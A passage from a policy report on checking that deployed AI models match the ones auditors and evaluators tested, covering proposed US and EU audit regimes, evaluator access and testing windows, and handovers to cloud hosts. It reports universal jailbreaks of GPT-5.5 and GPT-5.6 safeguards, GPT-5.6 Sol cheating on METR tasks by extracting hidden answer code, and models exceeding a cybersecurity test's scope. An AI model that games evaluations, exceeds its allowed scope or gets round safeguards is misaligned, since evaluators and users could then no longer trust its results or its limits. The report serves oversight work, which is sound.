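- Models it had verified did not achieve acceptable risk mitigation.

An IVO could keep its licence after a failure of verified models if it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and could show that the developer had not made them. This protects an honest IVO whose client ignores it. It also gives every IVO a reason to list as many weaknesses as possible, as evidence in case something later goes wrong. Clients may prefer an IVO that lists fewer weaknesses, which would give IVOs an opposing incentive.

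Losing a licence matters more because the bill shields IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct and would need clear and convincing evidence. The bill sets civil penalties for very large developers that break the assessment rules but none for IVOs.

The bill is less specific about how IVOs are paid than about how compliance auditors are paid. A very large developer must "retain" its IVO, which implies that the developer pays, but no clause forbids payment that depends on the findings. The Under Secretary would have to address this in rules on conflicts of interest and funding.

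### The missing check on the served model

The July text does not require anyone to check that the model a developer serves is the one the IVO assessed, though several provisions come close.

Transparency reports must be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", so software could collect and compare them. They must include the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and substantial modifications, along with any catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. But the developer doesn't have to give a hash of the weights, a snapshot name or the serving settings. Software could find in a report that a model had passed a test, but couldn't identify which files were tested.

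The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings or to follow up a substantial modification, a term whose limits a later section discusses. The IVO must file a supplementary report within seven days of deciding that new information or material changes to a model have invalidated an earlier finding. Both measures depend on someone noticing the change. An IVO would learn of substantial modifications from the transparency reports, but the developer has no duty to tell it about smaller ones. The IVO can ask for records and access to systems, so a diligent IVO could compare the assessed model with the deployed one on its own initiative.

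The rules for emergency orders are much stricter. If the Secretary of Commerce suspends a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the order by default also covers versions that someone has fine-tuned, quantized, pruned or merged with another model, as well as later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. The drafters evidently saw that a developer could evade a ban by altering the weights, but they did not apply the same reasoning to a favourable assessment, which a developer could still cite after making such changes.

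Regulation could fix this without another Act of Congress. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments and could prescribe the format of the reports. Those powers would probably allow a rule requiring each report to list the hashes and settings of the tested configuration, and requiring the IVO to compare them with a running service. The rule would add little work for a developer that already keeps a manifest.

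The bill is not law. It was introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925 and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By 17 September no AI bill had reached the House floor, although 11 had cleared committee over the summer (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill. The July text would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that text, lists the Illinois audit law among those the bill would displace, along with California's and New York's. The new version, which Trahan summarized on 19 November, would let more protective state laws stand, but she had not published its full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One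 AI Rulebook* (2026). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

### Notified bodies and the AI Office in the EU

The EU's AI Act already combines self-checking, private auditors and direct government testing. It treats AI in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and education as high-risk. For most of these uses, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it complies. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly check biometric systems for which the provider has not fully applied recognised standards, and products such as medical devices that already need outside approval.

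A notified body is usually a private testing organisation that a national authority has approved and can suspend. The provider chooses and pays the body. The body examines the technical documentation and the provider's quality management, can run its own tests, and can demand access to the trained model if other means of checking have failed. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate, a legal approval valid for a limited number of years.

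This procedure ties the certificate to the product more closely than the FRONTIER Act would. The provider must tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they need a new assessment. The body also audits the provider periodically and may retest the certified system. But it depends on the provider to report changes between audits, and most high-risk systems will never go through the procedure.

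The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, a buyer can't assume that a recruitment system on the European market has been through even the provider's own assessment under the Act.

The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or by other technical means, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. The Office therefore has the legal power to test a model in service instead of a copy prepared for the evaluation. The Act does not set a schedule for such tests, so how often they happen depends on the Office's staff and priorities.

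### How much an audit can rule out

Two audits with the same title can justify very different amounts of confidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish them. The levels depend on how much the auditor can examine and how much it must take on trust.

AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider it the best of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-3, the auditor takes even fewer assumptions for granted. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the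 company.

Brundage and colleagues hold that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the top level, an auditor would have to detect whether a developer was showing it one model and serving another to half its customers. Interviews won't reveal this if the staff lie or don't know, and logs won't if the developer can edit them. The auditor would need continuous records that the developer could not have forged, covering enough of its computers to rule out a hidden service. Tools for this are immature, few organisations have the staff to run such an audit, and developers would have to give outsiders lasting access to some of their most valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for rapid growth in the number of auditors and for research into making AI systems easier to audit.

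An ordinary AAL-1 audit would therefore usually take the identity of the served model on trust. At that level, an auditor can still catch accidental mismatches by comparing hashes or reading deployment records, and accidents may well be more common than fraud.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding expire automatically when one of its stated conditions fails, as Tern's certificate does. Automated monitoring would cover fast-changing parts such as the API and its configuration, while auditors would periodically recheck slower-changing ones such as governance.

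Several of the paper's many co-authors work at organisations that test or audit AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and their field would grow if governments adopted the plan. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim that society needs more auditing. It matters less for the claim that the strongest audits are not yet feasible, since that claim does little to promote them.

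### The dispute over licensed private auditors

Fathom, a non-profit, developed the IVO model and is its main advocate. In its statement on the bill, Fathom (2026) argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation. It therefore wants Congress to set one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and let licensed verifiers compete to find better ways of testing for it. The government would withdraw the licence of any verifier whose work failed in practice. Trahan's office made a related argument for the June draft, describing private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

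Credit rating agencies are a counterexample. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them and could take their business to a more generous rival. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. The US government had officially recognised the main agencies, but this form of licensing did not prevent the failures. Few companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold for very large developers, so an IVO might have only one or two clients and depend heavily on keeping each one.

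Supporters can reply that the bill gives the regulator a stronger hand, since it receives every report directly and must remove failing IVOs. But removal works only if failures come to light, and catastrophes are rare. Suppose that the clients of a careful IVO have a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and those of a careless one have a 2% chance. The probabilities of five years without one are

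$$0.99^5 \approx 0.95 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.98^5 \approx 0.90$$

so about nine in ten careless IVOs would have a clean record after five years. The Under Secretary wouldn't have to wait for a disaster, because the bill allows extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings. Using that power well would require government staff, or a second IVO, able to repeat the work. The more the government depends on private auditors because it lacks expertise, the harder it will find it to tell which of them are good.

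Changing how auditors earn their money might do more. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In one such model, a clearinghouse, developers would pay into a common fund and a neutral body would assign each of them an auditor. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar board to assign credit rating agencies, but the final law ordered a study first and the board never came into being. Developers could fairly object that an assigned auditor might lack the right expertise or pose a security risk. Letting them reject an assignment for stated reasons would address much of this objection.

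However auditors are paid, their tests may still be poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, accepts that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise. But CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure, that it is hard to predict how people will use a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Even an honest, independent auditor will produce an uninformative report if the test is poor. Fathom responds that competition will improve the tests. It may, but only if buyers or regulators can recognise a better test, and competing methods also make it harder to compare findings from different IVOs.

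Some legislators would rather have the government do the testing. The National AI Charter Act, a framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal released in October, would require high-risk systems to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that charter fees from AI companies would fund a new authority. Companies would still pay, but they could not choose their examiner or threaten to switch to another. Someone would also have to check that the system a company later put into service was the one the government had tested.

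## Giving outside evaluators the system that will be released

Evaluation findings apply to a released system only if the developer gives evaluators the same system it will release. Evaluators often get something slightly different, such as a checkpoint from a few weeks earlier, or the final weights with filters that later change. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed auditor ask for systems and records, but most evaluators today depend on what the developer agrees to provide.

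### What the evaluator needs

Training often continues until shortly before release, and a model's scores can fall as well as rise during that time. Anthropic compared successive snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, on about 200 tests of dangerous capabilities. On eight tests, an earlier snapshot scored clearly higher than a later one. On three of these, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the later snapshots scored lower because they refused more often. A version trained without the usual safeguards did not refuse and scored highly.

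An evaluator therefore needs the final checkpoint in two versions, one with the usual safeguards and one that refuses less often, which developers call "helpful-only" or "railfree". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that cybersecurity experts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with the launch version and switched to the less restricted one when the launch version refused. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that a high refusal rate limited what it could learn from one of its tests of the same model.

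The evaluator also has to know how the developer will serve the model. Under the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, risk assessment should take account of the surrounding software and the computing power available when the model runs. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, let GPT-5.5 use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on simulated computer networks. Performance was still improving at that limit, so a smaller token budget would have made the model look less capable.

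Short tests can miss rare successes. GPT-5.5 completed one of UK AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, a sequence of 32 steps, in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, the chance of seeing no success at all would be

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35 \quad \text{in ten attempts, and} \quad 0.9^{3} \approx 0.73 \quad \text{in three.}$$

The card for OpenAI's next model lists GPT-5.5's result as two in ten on what appears to be the same simulation. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and ten attempts are too few to show whether changing the checkpoint or settings had any effect.

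Finally, the evaluator needs a way to confirm after release that the public system is the one it was given to test. An evaluator that works through an API doesn't have the weights, so it can't hash them. The developer could give the evaluator a signed manifest when it supplies the system, and the evaluator could repeat some of its tests on the public service. SecureBio planned to rerun its tests after GPT-5.5's release because the checkpoints it had received differed slightly from the deployed model. Under the STREAM standard, developers should report such differences, but measuring their effect requires rerunning the tests.

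### Three levels of access

Developers that sign the EU code commit to using independent outside evaluators. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article on the code, a developer is exempt only if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or can't find a qualified evaluator. Signatories must give evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code doesn't define in practical terms.

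In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels (ALs) to fill the gap. They believe each level corresponds to one of the code's descriptions of appropriate access, but expect the match to shift as practice improves.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Description in the code | Suggested use | What a reassuring result leaves open |
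|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning; minimal information about how it was built | "Best practice" | Minor updates and low-risk models | Abilities that the evaluator's prompts failed to bring out |
| AL2, grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probability of each token; substantial information | "The state of the art" | Models with significantly greater capabilities | Abilities that a little more training would bring out |
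| AL3, white-box | All internal data and the ability to retrain the model; comprehensive information | "More innovative" processes | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result | Anything the evaluator lacked the time or skill to find |

Suppose a model gives a useless answer when an evaluator asks it to plan a cyberattack. With AL1 access, the evaluator can rephrase the question and read the model's reasoning, if the developer provides it, to see whether the model was unable to answer or withheld a better answer. With AL2, the evaluator can check whether the model assigned a high probability to a better answer but output a different one. With AL3, the evaluator can train the model on a few examples to see whether the ability appears. The AL3 test matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights, because anyone could then train the model in the same way.

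Deeper access reduces false negatives, in which the evaluator misses a dangerous ability. More time and information also reduce false positives, because the evaluator can check whether a surprising result repeats before reporting it.

Even with AL3 access, an evaluator may not be able to confirm which model it is testing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers provide some white-box tools through an API, so that evaluators can analyse a model without holding its weights. This protects the weights from theft, but the evaluator has to trust the developer about which files are behind the API unless it also gets a hash it can verify.

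### How long evaluators get

Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the Substack author miclchen. Miclchen used an AI model to collect published testing times and spot-checked the results. The table combines some of those figures with OpenAI's own.

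| Release | Evaluator | Reported window | Approximate weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | Under 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | Eight days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2–9 April, on two pre-release checkpoints | 6 |
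| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four private testing organisations | More than a month, from 3 June | Over 20 |

UK AISI had 3 days to test Claude Opus 4.6 and SecureBio had 6 days to test GPT-5.5, compared with the code's figure of 20 days. A short window with one evaluator doesn't prove that a developer broke the code, since the 20-day figure allows exceptions and several evaluators may work in parallel. The sample may also be unrepresentative because many developers don't disclose testing times.

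Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, is the clearest example of how a short testing window affects outside evaluators. It received checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January, and the model was released on 5 February. Apollo judged that it needed new experiments that would take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, argued in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that a few days was not enough for outside testers, though he expected he would have supported the release after proper testing.

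The longest window in the table is for a later release, GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the four organisations received an interface that mirrored the product, along with the reasoning of the system that screens answers. OpenAI kept changing the safeguards in response to what the organisations found, so they had the final version for only part of that window.

METR, a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a railfree version, along with the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding harness, and updated answers to METR's questions about risk. METR does not accept payment for this work, though developers give it access and free use of their models.

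METR tried to estimate the length of software task that Sol completes half the time, measured by how long a human would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement, so testing the right checkpoint established which model was evaluated but did not produce a reliable estimate of the task length.

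METR nevertheless concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It relied on the general trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion depended partly on the developer's own evidence.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the text. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Readers can reasonably trust what METR published, but the lack of a worse report doesn't show that no evaluator found anything worse.

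### Protecting the model during a test

Developers have good reasons to control access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could use token probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and that someone could use a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack. Criminals could use a leaked report on the safeguards to get around them. Evaluators who work for several developers might also unintentionally pass one developer's trade secrets to another.

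In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out a more systematic way to manage these risks. They led a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The report groups the risks into seven categories. An outsider might steal the model, reconstruct its capabilities or tamper with it. Someone might bypass its safeguards, expose material by accident or obtain an evaluator's login details. Access might also continue after the evaluation ends.

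The taskforce rated how severe each risk is for six kinds of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure. It then matched the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls and assigned each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. The controls are meant to fit the access, so an evaluator who only sends queries may need little more than a secure login, while one who studies the weights may have to work on the developer's premises.

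Several of the taskforce's principles translate directly into working arrangements:

- Under least privilege, an evaluator testing for biological risks gets no access to the training code.
- Time-bound access can mean an account that switches itself off when the evaluation ends.
- An organisation that assumes a breach will happen keeps records of who opened which files, so that it can trace a leak.

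The ratings are expert judgements about closed models. Google supported the project. The taskforce did not consider access by government regulators, who may need stronger rights than a private evaluator can negotiate.

The evaluator's own computers need protection too. On 3 August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI about 19 events in which models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. On 1 October, AISI described changes to the security of its evaluations. OpenAI has also encrypted the checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra and restricted who can use them.

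Setting up these precautions takes staff time, which partly explains why developers limit access. It is a weaker reason to limit an approved evaluator to a few days. Security concerns also justify limiting the depth of access more than its length. The risk of weight theft depends mainly on whether the evaluator can reach the weights, and a controlled interface can prevent that for a month as well as for a week. Longer access gives an attacker more time to exploit a stolen login, but the developer can monitor the account and revoke its access.

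### The untested safeguards of GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with two main layers of protection against criminal hacking. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and it ran a monitoring system in which a fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity and a second model examined them and blocked dangerous answers.

UK AISI tested these safeguards before release. After six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many different requests. The jailbreak made the model produce forbidden material for every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model used tools over many steps.

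OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards and gave UK AISI a new version. That version had a configuration problem, so UK AISI could not verify whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card it published on 23 April. It also reported separate tests by outside specialists, in which the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cybersecurity jailbreak they had found.

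Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), published that week, argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The article, by Shakeel Hashim, accepted that the new safeguards might work and that OpenAI could also ban suspicious accounts. The criticism is fair with regard to independent evidence. OpenAI's outside specialists supplied some, but the safeguards' success against attacks the specialists had already found is weak evidence that they would block attacks nobody has tried.

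Experience with GPT-5.6 makes that distinction more important. Under the most effective automated jailbreak, the model initially completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Yet UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but UK AISI expected further testing to find more. The testers had help that criminals would lack, such as the exact wording of the rules and live feedback from the classifiers. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards were stricter than GPT-5.5's, so another serious attempt on GPT-5.5 would probably also have succeeded.

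Despite the missing check, UK AISI's measurements of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities could still apply, because changing a filter does not alter what the weights can do. The tests used a representative launch checkpoint and a version with reduced refusals. A certificate for the safeguards, however, would have covered a configuration that OpenAI had replaced.

A simple test at handover might have caught the configuration problem earlier. The developer could run 20 requests that the new filter should block and 20 that it should allow, then send the results to the evaluator with the manifest. If the evaluator got different results from the same requests, both sides would know about the problem on the first day. Developers can also misconfigure their own tests. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health questions for this reason, 19 days after publishing them.

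### Late fixes and release dates

If the evaluator finds a serious weakness, the developer should fix it, but the test results then describe an older version of the system. Refusing to change the system after testing begins would ensure that the results still apply to the released version, but it would leave known faults in place. The schedule therefore has to leave time to test late changes.

Commercial pressure is a weaker reason for skipping those tests. Mowshowitz observed that the time between a developer's releases had fallen to a month or two, so a four-week evaluation could take up half of that time or more. A developer can train its next model during the evaluation, but it still loses sales, and a rival may release first. OpenAI also argues that broad access helps defenders find and repair weaknesses in their software, so delay can also harm the public. That harm has to be weighed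 against what criminals could do with the same model if its safeguards fail.

Testing after release can make up part of the loss. OpenAI offered rewards to selected researchers who could find universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. Such programmes test the deployed service, which avoids testing a different checkpoint from the one released. But they begin after criminals have gained access. Charnock and colleagues also point out that public safeguards and usage limits can hide a model's full abilities from evaluators.

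The following schedule shows how these pressures can combine for Heron 3, an invented model whose developer has agreed to 20 business days of outside testing.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 29 January | The developer fixes the weights and supplies both versions, with a signed manifest |
| 1–12 February | The evaluator measures dangerous capabilities |
| Monday 15 February | The evaluator begins testing the safeguards |
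| Thursday 18 February | It finds a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity requests |
| Wednesday 24 February | The developer finishes a new output filter and leaves the weights unchanged |
| Friday 26 February | The agreed testing period ends |
| Tuesday 2 March | Planned release |

Only three working days remain between the fix and the release. The developer could delay, ask for a partial retest, or release on time with a caveat.

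If the developer delays the release of Heron 3 to 12 March, the evaluator could spend ten business days, from 25 February to 10 March, on the new safeguards. The capability tests would not need repeating because the weights have not changed. Developers sometimes choose to wait. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back parts of that model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.

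For a partial retest, the evaluator might spend one day repeating the known jailbreak, one looking for new ones and one checking the results. Suppose the filter blocks the known jailbreak on all 60 requests in a random sample. The highest failure rate $p$ consistent with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.049$$

so the old attack could still work on nearly 5% of similar requests. The result says nothing about new attacks. If finding a new jailbreak takes $m$ hours on average, and the chance of success is the same in every hour, the probability of finding none in $t$ hours is $e^{-t/m}$. Suppose the new filter raised the average from six hours to thirty. The evaluator would then miss a jailbreak about 77% of the time in an eight-hour day, and about 20% of the time in 48 hours of work spread over the longer retest. A clean result after one day would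 therefore be weak evidence that the filter is secure.

If the developer released on time with a caveat, it would state that the evaluator had defeated the earlier safeguards and had not yet tested the new filter, and say when that testing would finish. OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had defeated GPT-5.5's earlier safeguards and could not verify the final ones, but gave no date for another test. A caveat lets customers decide how far to rely on the safeguards, but it doesn't protect the victims of someone who gets past them.

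The developer could also combine these options by releasing Heron 3 on 2 March but limiting its advanced cybersecurity functions to vetted customers until the longer retest ends. OpenAI planned a similar restriction for Astra, starting with a small group of testers. This would work for Heron 3 because the fix changed only a filter. If the developer had retrained the model to remove the weakness, the early February capability results would also come from a different model than the one released, and the evaluator would have to repeat at least some of those tests on the released model.

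## Keeping track of the model from developer to cloud host to deployer

Suppose that after Heron 3's release, a cloud company offers the model to its customers, and one of them, a recruitment firm, uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm has a contract with the cloud company but not with the developer, and the evaluator tested only what the developer supplied. To apply the evaluator's findings to the ranking tool, the firm needs a chain of custody, a record that links the tested system to the served one through every handover and change.

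### From developer to host

The developer can send the host the wrong checkpoint, leave out a file or include a faulty one. The host can see which files arrived, but not whether they are the ones the evaluator tested. The host can use a signed manifest to confirm that they are if the evaluator's report lists the same hashes.

The host also needs the right supporting files and settings, such as the chat template, which arranges a conversation into the format the model was trained on. Kimi K2 is a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an article from the project behind the popular model-serving program vLLM, describes an attempt to make Kimi K2 call tools as well on vLLM as it does on Moonshot's own service. The article advises hosts to use copies of the model with chat templates newer than a particular revision. A host with an older template could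 have had the right weights and still served the model badly.

The developer should be responsible for errors in the files it supplies, and the host for failing to install them as instructed. When the developer corrects a file, it should tell every host, because the old certificate no longer matches the corrected folder. The developer should also give hosts the settings it used in its own tests. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* refers testers to a recommended configuration and warns that accurate results require the correct setup.

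The developer and host may also stop supporting a model at different times. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere, another developer, retired one of its models about eleven months before Bedrock's date for it. A deployer that uses a model during this gap needs to know who still investigates faults and who can answer questions about the original evaluation.

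### Faults at the host

The host chooses the number format, serving software, filters and routing, and it may be the only party that knows when they change. Together AI states that it serves OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b in the MXFP4 format. Groq offers the same weights without disclosing the format, so its customers can't tell whether a test run in one format applies to the copy they use.

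A host can also alter a service by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of its Claude models' answers worse in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's routing sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
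- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or obvious errors in computer code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- New code for choosing the next token exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that prepares software for a particular chip. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may have affected two other models.

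Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests a change to the weights, so a hash of the weights would not have revealed any of these faults. The usual tests also missed them because, according to Anthropic, its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems.

A calculation shows how easily a test can miss a fault of this size. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, and misrouting spoils a quarter of the answers that would otherwise have been right. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the expected fall in the score is

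$$0.008 \times 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.0018$$

or about 0.2 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the score varies by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095$$

or about one point. At 16% the expected fall is 3.6 points, which a test would probably catch if someone ran it at the right hour.

The fault also affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. An evaluator could therefore have had a normal session while a customer got poor responses for hours.

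The misrouting rate also varied between hosts, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The wrong setting affected neither host. Anthropic finished correcting the routing on Vertex AI by 16 September and on Bedrock by 18 September. A Bedrock customer could therefore have a contract with Amazon but be affected by a fault that Anthropic had to repair. The record for such services should state who operates each part. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

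### A developer tests its hosts

Moonshot AI publishes a test that shows whether other companies serve its model properly. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* explains that customers tend to choose a host for speed and price and may overlook differences in accuracy. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documents another version of the test, in which the tester sends a fixed set of prompts to a host, records when the model calls a tool and what it asks the tool to do, and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API.

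The main measure is an F1 score, which is high when the host's copy calls tools on the same prompts as Moonshot's. If Moonshot's copy makes $m$ calls, the host's makes $h$, and they coincide on $a$ prompts, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{m+h}$$

A second measure is the share of calls that follow the required format.

On 15 November 2025, Moonshot's standard service for the Kimi K2 Thinking model made 1,958 tool calls, its faster Turbo service made 1,984, and the host Fireworks made 1,703. Every call from all three was correctly formatted, so the format check alone would have shown no difference. But Fireworks made 13% fewer calls than Moonshot's standard service. Even if each of its calls coincided with one of Moonshot's, its F1 score could be no higher than

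$$\frac{2 \times 1703}{1958 + 1703} \approx 0.93$$

Some disagreement is normal because Moonshot ran the test at a temperature of 1, which makes the output quite random. Moonshot lists a similarity of at least 73% even for its own Turbo service. EvalScope uses 2,000 prompts, half of Moonshot's set. If Moonshot ran all 4,000, two runs of the same model would rarely differ by more than about 90 calls. Moonshot's two services differ by only 26 calls, but the gap for Fireworks is 255, well outside that range.

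The test doesn't show what caused the gap. Fireworks could have used a different number format, an old chat template or faulty serving software. The test also covers only tool calls, so a host could pass it and still give poor medical answers. Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests by selling access to Kimi, so it has a reason to publicise their failures. This is less of a concern because the test is open source, so hosts can run it themselves and dispute a result.

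A developer could include such a test each time it hands over a model, along with its own results for comparison. The host would run the test after converting the weights and after each change to its serving software, then give its customers the results and the hash of the copy it serves.

### What the deployer adds

The recruitment firm writes the system prompt, connects its own records and may fine-tune the model on past hiring decisions. It knows what the tool is for, though the developer and the host might not. If it fine-tunes the model through the host's service, it may never hold the resulting weights and would then have to ask the host for their hash.

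*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that a company's additions to a model change at different rates. A company may fine-tune a model once but update the documents it retrieves every day. It may also move the fine-tuned model to another host or to its own computers. The company should therefore keep separate, dated entries for the original snapshot, the training data, the fine-tuned weights, the prompt and the retrieval sources.

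The firm should be responsible for what it adds. If the tool ranks women lower because the firm trained it on biased hiring decisions, the developer's evaluation could not have revealed this. But the firm may also find a fault that comes from the original model, so it needs a way to report faults to the cloud host and the developer. Schnurr suggests that companies agree on contacts for this in advance.

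Some deployers buy access from a reseller that the developer has not authorised, known as a shadow API, which adds a further handover.

### What outsiders can trace

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard measures how much of this chain is visible to the public. It has 29 questions about nine developers that sell access to their own models, in seven areas:

- version names
- change logs
- differences between a company's chatbot and its API
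- the retirement of old models
- links between safety evaluations and deployed versions
- reproducible answers
- support for outside monitoring

The maximum score is 37 points, because some answers are worth more than one point. The mean was 16.4 points, or 44%. OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20 and Google 18. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek scored 15 each, AI21 scored 12 and Meta 8. Cohere's percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere.

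| What the public can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Change log or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documented way to call one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Change log entries on the behaviour of individual models | 3 of 9 |
| Map from aliases to the snapshots behind them | 2 of 9 |
| Change log entries on safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
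| Safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| Usage policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Snapshot currently behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Way to tie an API response to the evaluation of what was served | 0 of 9 |

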